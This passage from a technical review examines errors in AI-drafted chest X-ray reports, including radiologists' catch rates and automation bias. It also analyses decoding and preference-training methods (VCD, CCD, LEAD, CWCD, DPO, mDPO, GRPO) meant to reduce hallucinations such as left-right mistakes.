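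The same study gives a rare measure of one type of error in unselected patients. A program searched the draft reports of 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothoraces that might need urgent treatment, without alerting any doctors. It flagged 78, and the radiologist's final report confirmed 56. It flagged 24 of the 33 cases that met the criteria and led a radiologist to contact the clinical team. The 22 false alarms are only a partial count of invented pneumothoraces, because the program ignored patients with recent surgery and drafts with words such as "tiny" or "stable". The matching rules that Huang and colleagues describe check for the finding but not its side, so a draft that put a pneumothorax in the wrong lung could count as correct.

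Human errors in reading these X-rays can also harm patients. A preliminary reading missed one patient's large pneumothorax, and the patient went home from the emergency department before the hospital called them back six hours later. A draft that flagged the pneumothorax might have prevented the discharge.

Later studies have reported larger time savings. Carey, in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, describes a follow-up at Northwestern with 52,230 CT scans, in which reporting became nearly a quarter more efficient. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports a prospective study in which two junior radiologists wrote separate reports on each patient, one starting from a draft. The reports based on drafts averaged 4.36 for quality, and the others 4.12. A senior radiologist then revised and finalised the reports,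 so the scores don't show which errors would have reached patients without this check.

### Whether radiologists catch the errors

If drafts contain D errors and R of them remain after review, the share that radiologists catch is

1 − R/D.

The MAIRA-X study estimated the errors in drafts but had no signed reports based on them, and the Northwestern study examined signed reports without counting the errors in their drafts. By planting errors in drafts, researchers can measure both the errors radiologists are given and those that remain in the signed reports.

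In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three readers, two of them still in training, reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a standard template for a normal scan or a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 had inserted one to three errors into half the drafts. The signed reports contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors with the drafts and 0.38 with the template, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the drafts.

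By those averages, about eight significant errors remained across the 30 draft-based reports. The drafts probably started with 15 to 45 planted errors, so the readers must have removed many of them, unless most were trivial. But the eight may include the readers' own mistakes, and the paper doesn't give a separate catch rate for planted errors. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, which would draw attention to an invented finding or one on the wrong side, but not to a missing one. Several of the researchers work for a company that develops radiology AI.

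The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger experiment with a much worse result. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

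This is strong evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. But the suggestion was a single category rather than a draft report, and a real system might be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. Fewer errors could make readers trust the system even more, or could just leave them less to catch. Sharma and colleagues did not test for automation bias and say that future studies should.

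Very short reporting times raise the same concern. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median time to report a normal chest X-ray fell from two minutes to 12 seconds with drafts, and a quarter of these reports took 8 seconds or less. The radiologists may still have looked at the images. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which radiologists read the normal ones in about 13 seconds without AI. Much of the time saved may have come from less typing and dictation, but 12 seconds leaves little time to compare each statement with the image.

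Doctors miss some errors in reports even when they are looking for them. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which researchers planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions in 200 reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, and less senior doctors found 80.0%. The review gives no separate figure for left-right confusions.

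### Restructuring reports without images

In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (October 2026), Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues used a language model, gpt-oss-120B, to turn German radiology reports into forms with a separate field for each topic. The model chose from 150 templates and copied the content of each report into the right fields. It received no images, and the correct answers were already written in the reports.

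Five radiologists in training compared 920 of the forms with the original reports. They found unsupported content in the forms for 5 of 513 radiography reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). A senior radiologist then identified the main error in the 50 radiography forms and 50 CT forms that differed most from their corrected versions.

| Main error | Radiography | CT |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 31 | 32 |
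| Wrong or misplaced | 16 | 13 |
| Unsupported content | 1 | 3 |
| Unclassified | 2 | 2 |

Wrong or misplaced content was therefore the main error in at least 3% of all forms of each type, and the true share may be higher because nobody classified the rest. A misplaced statement can be correct but in the wrong field, such as a heart finding under "lungs". This resembles misbinding, and it happened without an image, so not every pairing error in a machine-written report has to come from vision. But the category also includes plain copying mistakes, and the published counts don't separate the two.

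The rates of 1.0% and 1.5% are much lower than those in HalluCXR, but they come from a different task. The language model was given every correct statement as text, whereas the models in HalluCXR had to work from the X-ray. It could also write "not mentioned" in any field, while a model drafting a report has no original text to show where it should leave a gap. The 920 forms also exclude cases in which the model chose an unsuitable template.

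Studies also differ in what they treat as correct. Puttkammer and colleagues checked each form against the original report, not the scan. If a radiologist had written "left" for an effusion on the right, copying the mistake would count as correct in this study but as a laterality error in a study that checked the image.

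## Trials of methods applied while the model writes

Radiologists miss some of the errors in machine-written drafts, so developers also try to prevent them. They can change how the model picks each word, often without retraining it. Many methods for doing this build on contrastive decoding, a technique for text-only models that compares two sets of predictions for the next word.

### From two models to two images

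*Contrastive Decoding* (2022) introduced the technique with a large language model, the expert, and a small one, the amateur. Both read the same text. The amateur shares the expert's bad habits, such as repetition, in a stronger form, so the method favours words that the expert rates much more highly than the amateur does. It picks the word with the highest value of

log p_expert(word) − log p_amateur(word).

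Small models also get a lot right, including basic grammar, and subtraction penalises that too. It can even favour an absurd word that the expert considers very unlikely and the amateur considers more unlikely still. The method therefore allows only words that pass a plausibility threshold, which *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding For Open-ended Text* (2022) writes in this form (with β here for the threshold setting):

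p_expert(word) ≥ β × p_expert(likeliest word).

For images, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, kept one model and changed its input. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the model on the real image v and on a distorted copy v′, usually one with added noise. The noisy copy should leave the model with little but its language prior, so subtracting those predictions should bring out what the image contributes. For a prompt x, the score of a word y is

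(1 + α) · log p(y | v, x) − α · log p(y | v′, x),

where α sets the strength of the contrast. The threshold works as before, using the probabilities from the real image. With α = 1, the word with the highest score is the one with the highest p(y | v, x)² / p(y | v′, x).

Suppose a model is naming the colour of a green banana and gives these probabilities:

| Next word | Real image | Noisy image | Real² / noisy |
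|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 50% | 80% | 0.31 |
| green | 40% | 10% | 1.60 |
| purple | 1% | 0.005% | 2.00 |

"Yellow" no longer ranks first because it is even more likely when the model can't see the banana clearly. Without a threshold, "purple" would rank first instead. With β = 0.1, a word needs at least a tenth of the top probability, which is 5% here. This excludes "purple", so the model writes "green".

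Contrastive decoding helps only if the clear image makes the correct word more likely than the noisy copy does. Suppose an X-ray shows a right effusion, but the model has attached it to the left lung and gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%. If noise hides the side completely, the model gives each word 50% for the noisy copy. The contrast raises "left" from 60% to 69%. The mistake came from the model's reading of the image, so removing the language prior strengthens it. Contrastive decoding can correct errors that come from the prior, but there is no reason to expect it to correct misbinding.

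### Better scores with more invented objects

Much of the evidence for VCD comes from POPE, the benchmark of yes/no questions about objects in photographs. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without VCD on several versions of POPE, two of which are in the table. The correct answer to half of the questions is "yes", so the last two columns can be calculated from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers.

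| Images and questions | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Absent objects marked present | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | Usual decoding | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2.1% | 23.7% |
| | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 7.8% | 15.0% |
| GQA, adversarial | Usual decoding | 80.9% | 54.0% | 23.1% | 15.1% |
| | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 35.3% | 8.7% |

On the MSCOCO questions, accuracy rose because the model missed fewer objects. But it also invented more than three times as many objects as before, and this is the error VCD is supposed to reduce. On the GQA questions, where the model already said "yes" too often, the same shift toward "yes" lowered accuracy.

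The final answers shift towards "yes" because the method subtracts predictions made from noisy images, and those predictions lean towards "no". The noisy images were meant to bring out hallucinations, but the model mostly denied that objects were there. It answered "yes" to 28.2% of the MSCOCO questions with a noisy image, compared with 39.2% with a clear one.

To check whether this push was enough to produce the gains, Yin and colleagues built two fake remedies that did not improve the model's grasp of the photographs. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. The second was more accurate than VCD in all nine comparisons, which covered three models and three versions of POPE on MSCOCO images.

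### When the threshold does the work

A second explanation applies when a model samples its answers, picking each word at random according to its probability. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 is asked whether a photograph contains a mobile phone. It assigns a probability of 91.2% to "no", which is correct, and 8.8% to "yes". If it always picked the most likely word, it would always answer this question correctly, but with sampling it is wrong 8.8% of the time.

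With β = 0.1, a word needs a probability of at least 0.1 × 91.2% = 9.12%. "Yes" is just below that, so the model always picks "no", the only word left. The improvement comes from the threshold alone, without any contrast between images.

For a question with two possible answers, the threshold removes the less likely one if its probability is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. If "yes" had a probability of 15%, the cut-off would be 8.5% and the model could still output it. The threshold therefore removes the randomness only when the model already gives one answer a high probability.

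Yin and colleagues also tested the threshold without the contrast, using three models and three versions of POPE on GQA images. The threshold alone raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, and full VCD raised it by 2.0. The threshold therefore accounts for about 70% of the gain from contrastive decoding, although they attribute nearly all of it to the threshold. The push towards "yes" may explain some of the rest.

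### What remains open for written reports

Neither explanation applies directly to X-ray reports. Reports don't give yes-or-no answers, so the method can't favour "yes". Report-writing models also normally take the likeliest word at each step, so the threshold has no random sampling to suppress.

On photo captioning, which is closer to report writing, VCD raised the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%. Longer captions could explain part of the increase. The experiments used older general-purpose models and everyday photographs, so a contrastive method designed for X-rays might still help.

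In a more direct test, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CCD*, applied VCD to MAIRA-2, Microsoft's report-writing model, on 2,461 examinations from MIMIC-CXR. RadGraph-F1, which compares the medical terms and relations in two reports, fell from 16.23 to 15.90 (out of 100). The CheXbert score for five common findings rose from 16.1 to 19.2. This pattern would fit a model that names more findings without describing them any better, much like a model that says "yes" more often.

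None of the eleven general-purpose methods in the comparison raised RadGraph-F1 above 16.42. But Zhang and colleagues used the settings recommended for ordinary photographs, and tuning them for X-rays might have helped.

### Adding a classifier to the decoder

Their own method, Clinical Contrastive Decoding (CCD), brings in a second model, a classifier trained to detect diseases on chest X-rays. It works in three steps:

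1. The classifier estimates the probability of each of the 14 CheXpert findings.
2. A program adds the findings above 50% to the prompt. The report-writing model predicts the next word with and without this addition, and CCD averages the two sets of log-probabilities.
3. CCD raises or lowers the scores of words that name a finding, depending on the classifier's probability for it.

Despite the method's name, the second step averages predictions instead of subtracting them. In the third step, a finding with probability s gets an adjustment of log(s / (1 − s)), limited to ±log 10. By default, the final score includes half of this adjustment. For an effusion with a probability of 0.9, half the adjustment is ½ log 9 = log 3, which triples the odds of the word "effusion" relative to words that get no adjustment. A probability of 0.2 halves the odds.

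CCD raised MAIRA-2's RadGraph-F1 from 16.23 to 19.01, a 17% improvement. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the classifier's output with random numbers, the score dropped to 16.51, so about nine-tenths of the gain depended on what the classifier had found in the X-ray. In another test, they skipped the averaging and used only the predictions from the prompt with the added findings, but kept the third step. This version scored 18.45, which preserved 80% of the gain. Most of the benefit evidently came from giving the model the classifier's findings, and the averaging added a little more.

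The size of the gain also depends on how weak the original model was. MAIRA-2 started with a CheXbert score of 16.1 for the five common findings, while two other radiology models, LLaVA-Rad and Libra, scored 58.2 and 59.5. MAIRA-2 had no earlier scans or side views, as in the Seoul study. CCD left LLaVA-Rad's score almost unchanged at 58.2 and raised Libra's only to 60.0. Libra's RadGraph-F1 still rose by 11%, so the added prompt may also improve how a model words its findings.

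A classifier of this kind can't correct a laterality error, because the 14 labels don't specify left or right. In a separate test of short answers about chest X-rays, CCD raised LLaVA-Med's overall F1 from 41.5 to 45.1, but the model's score on location questions fell from 10.7 to 10.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to findings that the classifier's categories don't cover well.

### Classifiers inside every layer

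Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, built the classifiers into the report-writing model itself. Layer-wise Expert-aligned Decoding (LEAD) attaches 14 small classifiers to the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL. It combines their internal features, giving more weight to findings that the classifiers consider likely, and feeds the result into every layer of the language model. At each layer, the vector h for a word becomes

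h′ = h + α · W(g ⊙ m).

Here m is the classifiers' signal, adapted to that layer and word. The gate g contains numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each part of the signal gets through, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. W is a learned matrix, and α is a learned strength. LEAD needs training, unlike VCD and CCD, and it isn't contrastive decoding because it doesn't subtract anything.

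The researchers compared several versions on CheXpert Plus, a collection of X-rays and reports. The scores are the average F1 for the 14 findings.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | F1 |
|---|---|
| No classifiers | 0.274 |
| Classifiers trained, but their signal not used for writing | 0.275 |
| Signal added to each layer without a gate | 0.279 |
| Gate, but the same signal for every layer | 0.281 |
| Classifiers' findings written into the prompt | 0.291 |
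| Full LEAD | 0.346 |

Putting the findings in the prompt accounted for most of the gain in CCD but only about a quarter of the gain in LEAD, so the way the signal reaches the model seems to matter as much as the classifier does. The jump to 0.346 is hard to explain, though, because gates and layer-specific signals each did little alone, and full LEAD improved the 2-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models by only 0.006 and 0.012.

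Unlike the prompt version, LEAD also adds trainable parts to every layer. Testing a version with the same parts but no classifier signal would show how much those parts contribute by themselves. F1 also favours LEAD, because it counts the same 14 findings that the classifiers learn to detect. On GREEN, which uses a language model to look for errors in the report, the scores were closer: 0.210 without classifiers, 0.218 with the prompt and 0.235 with LEAD.

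### Does the model drift from the image?

The third radiology method targets a problem that may worsen as the report gets longer. Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) argue in *CWCD* that a model relies less on the X-ray and more on its own text as it writes. If it has already reported an enlarged heart, it may add pulmonary oedema, because heart failure often causes both.

Researchers measured how much attention LLaVA-Rad gave to the image as it wrote reports on 100 X-rays. Each attention head divides a total weight of one among all the tokens it can draw on. For each new word, the researchers added up the weight each head gave to the visual tokens, took the highest total in each layer and averaged these totals over the layers. This average fell steadily as the report grew, while the weight on the text rose.

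A decline of this kind is partly automatic, because each head divides a fixed total of attention among more tokens as the text grows. With 576 visual tokens and evenly spread attention, the image gets 92% of the total when there are 50 text tokens and 70% when there are 250. Reports also tend to put stock phrases about the bones near the end, and these may need less visual detail. The measurement is consistent with drift but doesn't show that drift causes errors.

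Category-Wise Contrastive Decoding (CWCD) splits the report into eight categories, such as lungs, pleura and heart. It writes each one from a fresh start with its own small set of trained parameters, so a finding in one category can't influence the wording of the next. Within each category, CWCD contrasts the X-ray with a copy in which the relevant region is masked. If "oedema" stays just as likely with the lungs hidden, the contrast doesn't boost it over words that depend on the lungs.

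Srivastava and colleagues tested the two parts separately on MIMIC-CXR:

| Version | RadGraph-F1 | F1 for 55 findings |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 24.06 | 62.12 |
| Contrast only | 24.70 | 59.98 |
| Separate categories only | 27.31 | 62.57 |
| Both | 27.96 | 62.51 |

Writing by category produced 83% of the gain in RadGraph-F1. The contrast added 0.65 points and left the F1 for findings almost unchanged. Its effect may have been small partly because the strict threshold keeps only words at least half as likely as the top one. Once a word has more than two-thirds of the probability, no other word can meet the threshold, so the contrast can't change which word is chosen.

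The success of separate categories supports the idea of drift, but the specialised training for each category could also explain it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of a fresh start. Full CWCD had higher precision than LLaVA-Rad (68.6 versus 65.5) but lower recall (61.1 versus 63.4), so its reports contained fewer false findings but missed more real ones.

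In the MIMIC-CXR test, the masks came from radiologists' eye movements and from marks radiologists had drawn around abnormalities on the same images. These masks gave the contrast some help that a hospital wouldn't have. On a second collection, IU-Xray, an automatic detector drew the masks, and CWCD still scored 35.7 on RadGraph-F1, against 33.4 for LLaVA-Rad. CWCD is slow because it writes eight sections and runs the model twice for every word. Mingchen Gao, one of the researchers, calls the project exploratory in Page (2026), *New AI method curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports*.

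### Step-by-step reasoning

If longer text weakens a model's use of the image, reasoning at length before answering could cause more hallucinations. It could also prevent some by letting the model work through the image one part at a time.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the versions of Qwen2.5-VL they were trained from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on all five visual perception benchmarks, at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Models trained first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, did worse than those trained by reinforcement learning alone. The extra training changed more than answer length, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

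A second experiment varied the length within a single model. The researchers averaged the model's internal states over long and short pieces of reasoning, took the difference and added a multiple of it at every layer:

S′ = S + α(S_long − S_short).

A positive α lengthened the reasoning, and a negative α shortened it. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell. The best length was shorter for questions about what an image contained than for mathematics, but leaving the reasoning empty also lowered accuracy.

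The long examples may have come from harder questions, so the added vector could encode difficulty or doubt as well as length. But Liu and colleagues saw a similar trend when they capped the number of tokens or prompted the model to continue with the word "Wait", so difficulty or doubt is less likely to explain the whole effect. Comparing lengths across different tasks can also mislead, as with HalluCXR's long, speculative lists of possible diagnoses.

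In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that most captions contained a hallucination when the model's preceding reasoning mentioned an invented object, and almost none did when the reasoning mentioned none. They interpret this as errors in the reasoning causing errors in the caption, but a confusing photograph could cause both. Correcting the reasoning and then letting the model finish would be a better test.

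To reduce hallucination, C3PO first removes the 10% of reasoning tokens that a scoring program rates least informative and trains the model on the shortened text. It then uses preference training to favour corrected reasoning. On 300 photographs, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 40.7% to 35.3% for one model, Orsta-R1, and from 36.7% to 35.0% for another, R1-Onevision. The second drop is only five captions. Because C3PO removes so little text and also corrects the reasoning, these results can't establish that shorter reasoning is safer.

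*MCPO* (Shu, 2026) chooses which reasoning steps to cut by a rule closer to contrastive decoding. It compares each step with and without the image, and removes steps that don't depend on the image. This could remove unsupported guesses, but it could also remove necessary arithmetic, which doesn't depend on the image either.

Liu and Fang tested only models that are small by the standards of late 2026, and reasoning doesn't generally make stronger models perform worse. Extra reasoning slightly improved Gemini 4 Carbon's answers to the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam* and helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 search for a red T among other letters. But when PVFH-Bench questions wrongly assumed an object was present, reasoning lowered average accuracy, perhaps because it gave the models more opportunity to build on the false assumption.

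## Trials of preference training and reinforcement learning

Developers can also retrain a model to write more accurate answers. In preference training, they give it pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. Both techniques come from work on text-only models. With images, the model may learn to write differently without making better use of the picture.

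### Direct preference optimisation

In supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary way to adapt a model, developers train it to predict the words of correct answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, also uses wrong answers. Each training example has an image m, a question q, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₀. A frozen copy of the model serves as a reference, and the reward for an answer y is

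r(m, q, y) = β · log [π(y | m, q) / π_ref(y | m, q)].

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π_ref is the probability from the frozen copy, and β sets how strongly a change in probability counts. The loss is

−log σ(r(m, q, y₁) − r(m, q, y₀)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The difference in rewards is then 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63.

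The loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers. It falls if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, so a model can lower its loss while becoming less likely to write the correct answer.

### Winning a pair without the image

Suppose every pair of answers differs only in whether an effusion is on the right or the left, and "right" is correct in a share p of the pairs. A model that ignores the X-rays can still favour "right" by a fixed margin c. Its average loss is

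−p · log σ(c) − (1 − p) · log σ(−c),

which is lowest when σ(c) = p. If "right" is correct 90% of the time, the loss can fall from 0.69 to 0.33 without any use of the images. If the two sides are equally common, no fixed margin lowers the loss, and the model has to use the X-ray.

Real pairs often contain many such cues. For example, if a language model writes the rejected answers by adding invented findings to correct answers, the rejected ones may be longer or use different phrases. The model being trained can then learn to avoid those phrases whatever the image shows.

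Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, trained two versions of Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs about photographs, one with the images and one without them. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, a test of hallucination in longer answers, so the model could evidently learn as much from the text alone.

Their remedy adds pairs in which the text stays the same and the image changes. The model has to give the correct answer a higher reward with the original image m₁ than with an altered image m₀:

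−log σ(r(m₁, q, y₁) − r(m₀, q, y₁)).

One loss compares the reward for the correct answer given the original image with the reward for the same answer given a random crop of that image. If the model ignores the image, the two rewards are equal and the loss stays at 0.69. A further term penalises the model if the correct answer becomes less likely than it was before training.

On 300 photographs, ordinary DPO lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with an invented object from 54.7% to 49.0%, and mDPO lowered it to 35.7%. For Bunny, the share was 43.0% before training, 44.3% after DPO and 27.0% after mDPO. Bunny may have improved partly because its captions mentioned fewer objects. On another benchmark, they covered 67.4% of the objects present, down from 75.6%.

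Altered images can also create a shortcut. If every rejected image is noisy, a model can meet the training objective by giving lower probabilities to all answers about noisy images, without checking whether the answer fits the image. Using a second clear image that differs in the relevant detail as the rejected image avoids this shortcut.

### Nine variants on medical images

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, compared nine versions of preference training on two medical models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. Five versions changed the text, two changed the image and two changed both. They trained each model on examples built from 10,000 instructions in its original training data.

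The tests covered 8,231 questions about scans and pathology slides, captions for 164 medical images, and reports on 1,031 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. To score captions and reports, GPT-4o split each reference text into single statements and judged whether the model's text supported or contradicted each one. Completeness was the share of statements that the model's text supported, with half credit for partial support. An invented finding counted against the model only if it contradicted the reference text.

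The table gives LLaVA-Med's completeness and its accuracy on questions, in per cent. "NLL" is an added term that rewards predicting the correct answer, as fine-tuning does.

| Training | Rejected example | Questions | Captions | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.7 | 9.11 | 15.83 |
| Fine-tuning | – | 41.0 | 9.66 | 10.96 |
| Text-Hallu | Correct answer with errors added by GPT-4o | 41.3 | 12.22 | 11.02 |
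| Text-Hallu + NLL | Same | 42.0 | 10.67 | 13.12 |
| Text-Noise | Model's own answer to a noisy image | 39.0 | 9.80 | 17.70 |
| Text-Noise + NLL | Same | 40.6 | 9.85 | 13.13 |
| IRPO | The model's own answer least like the correct one | 39.0 | 9.12 | 18.33 |
| Image-Noise | Noisy image | 40.0 | 8.22 | 12.24 |
| Image-ROI | Image with noise over the relevant region | 41.0 | 10.74 | 11.34 |
| mDPO | Cropped image, and the model's answer to it | 41.9 | 10.44 | 12.75 |
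| MMedPO | Noise over the relevant region, and GPT-4o's errors | 40.1 | 11.38 | 10.82 |

Every variant of preference training raised accuracy above that of the original model, but so did fine-tuning. The best variant beat fine-tuning by 1.0 percentage point for LLaVA-Med and 1.3 points for HuatuoGPT-Vision. HuatuoGPT-Vision's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 51.9% with fine-tuning and to 53.2% with Text-Hallu, its best variant. Across both models, only 7 of the 18 preference training results were better than fine-tuning. Most of the apparent benefit of preference training may therefore come from additional training on correct answers.

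Text-Hallu improved LLaVA-Med's captions by 3.11 points but worsened its reports by 4.81. Fine-tuning worsened the reports by almost the same amount, 4.87 points, so the harm probably came from the training examples rather than the preference loss. HuatuoGPT-Vision's reports changed little, by between −0.30 and +0.99 points.

The Image-Noise variant cut contradictions in LLaVA-Med's captions from 19.56% to 9.35%, the largest drop of any variant, but the captions also supported fewer of the correct statements than before. Fewer contradictions therefore don't always mean that a model interprets images more accurately.

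### Milder misreadings

Kim and colleagues also had a rehabilitation physician and a medical student examine LLaVA-Med's answers to 40 captioning and 40 X-ray cases. They rated a misreading of the image as severe if it could compromise the diagnosis, and as minor if it left the clinical meaning largely intact.

| Training | Captions, severe | Captions, minor | Reports, severe | Reports, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
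| None | 82.5% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 15.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| Text-Hallu | 50.0% | 30.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| MMedPO | 67.5% | 17.5% | 60.0% | 35.0% |

Text-Hallu's preference training made many errors less serious without removing them. It reduced severe misreadings in captions from 82.5% to 50.0%, but the share of captions with any misreading, severe or minor, fell only from 90% to 80%. For reports, that share fell from 97.5% to 92.5%.

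Vaguer language may explain part of the change, because a report that doesn't name a lobe avoids the risk of naming the wrong one. The reviewers counted three reports from the untrained model that confused left and right or another direction, and one after Text-Hallu. Over the same 40 X-rays, the number of reports that named a location too broadly, such as "right lung" instead of "right lower lobe", rose from 9 to 22.

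### Pairs that differ in one detail

Based on the reviewers' findings, Kim and colleagues built preference pairs around four kinds of error: the wrong type of scan, the wrong organ, the wrong side or direction, and a location that is too broad. A program searched each training example for words such as "CT", "lung" or "right". GPT-4o then replaced one of these words with a plausible but wrong alternative and left the rest of the answer unchanged. For example, if the correct answer described a finding on the right, the rejected answer placed it on the left.

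Each image pair included a retrieved real image that differed in the same detail and matched in the others. For example, an image with disease on the right might be paired with one showing disease on the left. The model can't identify the rejected image by noise, so it has to tell the two sides apart.

This training raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy on questions to 45.6%, 3.6 points above the best earlier variant and 4.6 points above fine-tuning. The table gives the result for the 522 questions about side or direction separately.

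| Training | All questions | Side or direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 26.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| Best earlier variant for each column | 42.0% | 32.9% |
| Targeted pairs, text only | 45.5% | 35.9% |
| Targeted pairs, image only | 45.6% | 36.0% |
| Targeted pairs, both | 45.4% | 35.9% |

The trained model scored 9.4 points higher than the untrained model on questions about side or direction, which is a substantial gain, but its 3.1-point lead over the best earlier variant amounts to only about 16 questions. It still got nearly two-thirds of the questions in this category wrong. The category also includes words such as "upper" and "posterior", and there is no separate figure for left and right.

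The three versions had almost the same scores, so the matched images added nothing measurable to the text pairs. Changing a single word may remove most other cues, which would force the model to use the image even with text pairs alone. The gain may instead have come from the choice of examples, which all contain the kinds of words covered by the test questions. Fine-tuning a model on the correct answers from the same pairs would help separate these explanations, as would repeating the test without the images.

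Kim and colleagues tested the targeted pairs only on questions. Whether the training also reduces laterality errors in full X-ray reports is unknown.

### Mentions of scans the model never had

An earlier experiment used preference training on a narrower problem, in which models wrote phrases such as "unchanged since the previous study" when they had no previous study. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, collected 19,806 MIMIC-CXR reports that probably contained such phrases and had GPT-4 edit them. For example, "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". They used each edited report as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one.

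Most lines were the same in both reports, and ordinary DPO would penalise a model for writing the correct lines in the rejected report. The researchers therefore also tried multiplying the log-probability of each unchanged line by a weight γ. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and with γ = 0 only the edited lines count.

| Training | Lines per report that mention an earlier scan | Reports with a major error |
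|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 64% |
| Fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 70% |

A program counted the mentions in reports on 1,383 examinations. DPO cut them by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while fine-tuning made almost no difference. This may be partly because GPT-4's editing left about 40% of the mentions in place. Fine-tuning taught the model to write these remaining mentions. In DPO's preference pairs, many of them appeared in both the preferred and the rejected report, so the loss did less to encourage them.

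The last column comes from 33 examinations that a radiologist or radiology trainee reviewed without knowing which model had written each report. The share of reports with a clinically significant error didn't fall with any version of DPO. With γ = 0.5, which removed the most mentions of earlier scans, it rose from 64% to 85% (from 21 reports to 28). The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the model interpreted the X-rays more accurately after it stopped referring to scans it didn't have.

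### Habits of wording and errors of sight

These results suggest that preference training removes a habit of wording more easily than a visual error. A model that isn't given an earlier scan should never write "unchanged", whatever the X-ray shows, so one adjustment to its language prior improves every report. The right correction for an effusion reported on the wrong side depends on the patient, so making "left" less likely would fix some reports but add errors to others.

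But Banerjee and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used different models, preference pairs and measures, so their results can't be compared directly. Severe misreadings became less common after Text-Hallu, so preference training may have some effect on visual errors. A fairer test would be to train one model on equal numbers of two kinds of pair, one that changes mentions of earlier scans and one that changes left to right or right to left, and count both kinds of error in its reports.

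A model that consistently uses the viewer's left and right instead of the patient's might respond well to training, even though its errors look visual, because it only has to swap the two words. A model that unpredictably binds findings to the wrong lung has no such rule to learn. If the encoder has completely lost the relevant detail, training on preference pairs can't restore it unless the training also changes the encoder.

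### Scoring a model's own reports

Reinforcement learning doesn't need ready-made pairs. Most recent work on X-ray reports uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several reports on the same X-ray, and a program gives each a reward, usually by comparing it with the radiologist's report. The advantage of report i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

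Training makes the words of reports with a positive advantage more likely and those of reports with a negative advantage less likely. If four reports receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4.

When reinforcement learning compares a model's own reports with each other, the model can't learn to correct a mistake that appears in all of them. If a model names the correct side of an effusion in 10% of its attempts, a group of eight reports has a 57% chance of including at least one with the correct side (1 − 0.9⁸). If the model is correct only 1% of the time, the chance is 8%. In preference training, the correct answer can come from the radiologist's report, so the model doesn't have to generate it.

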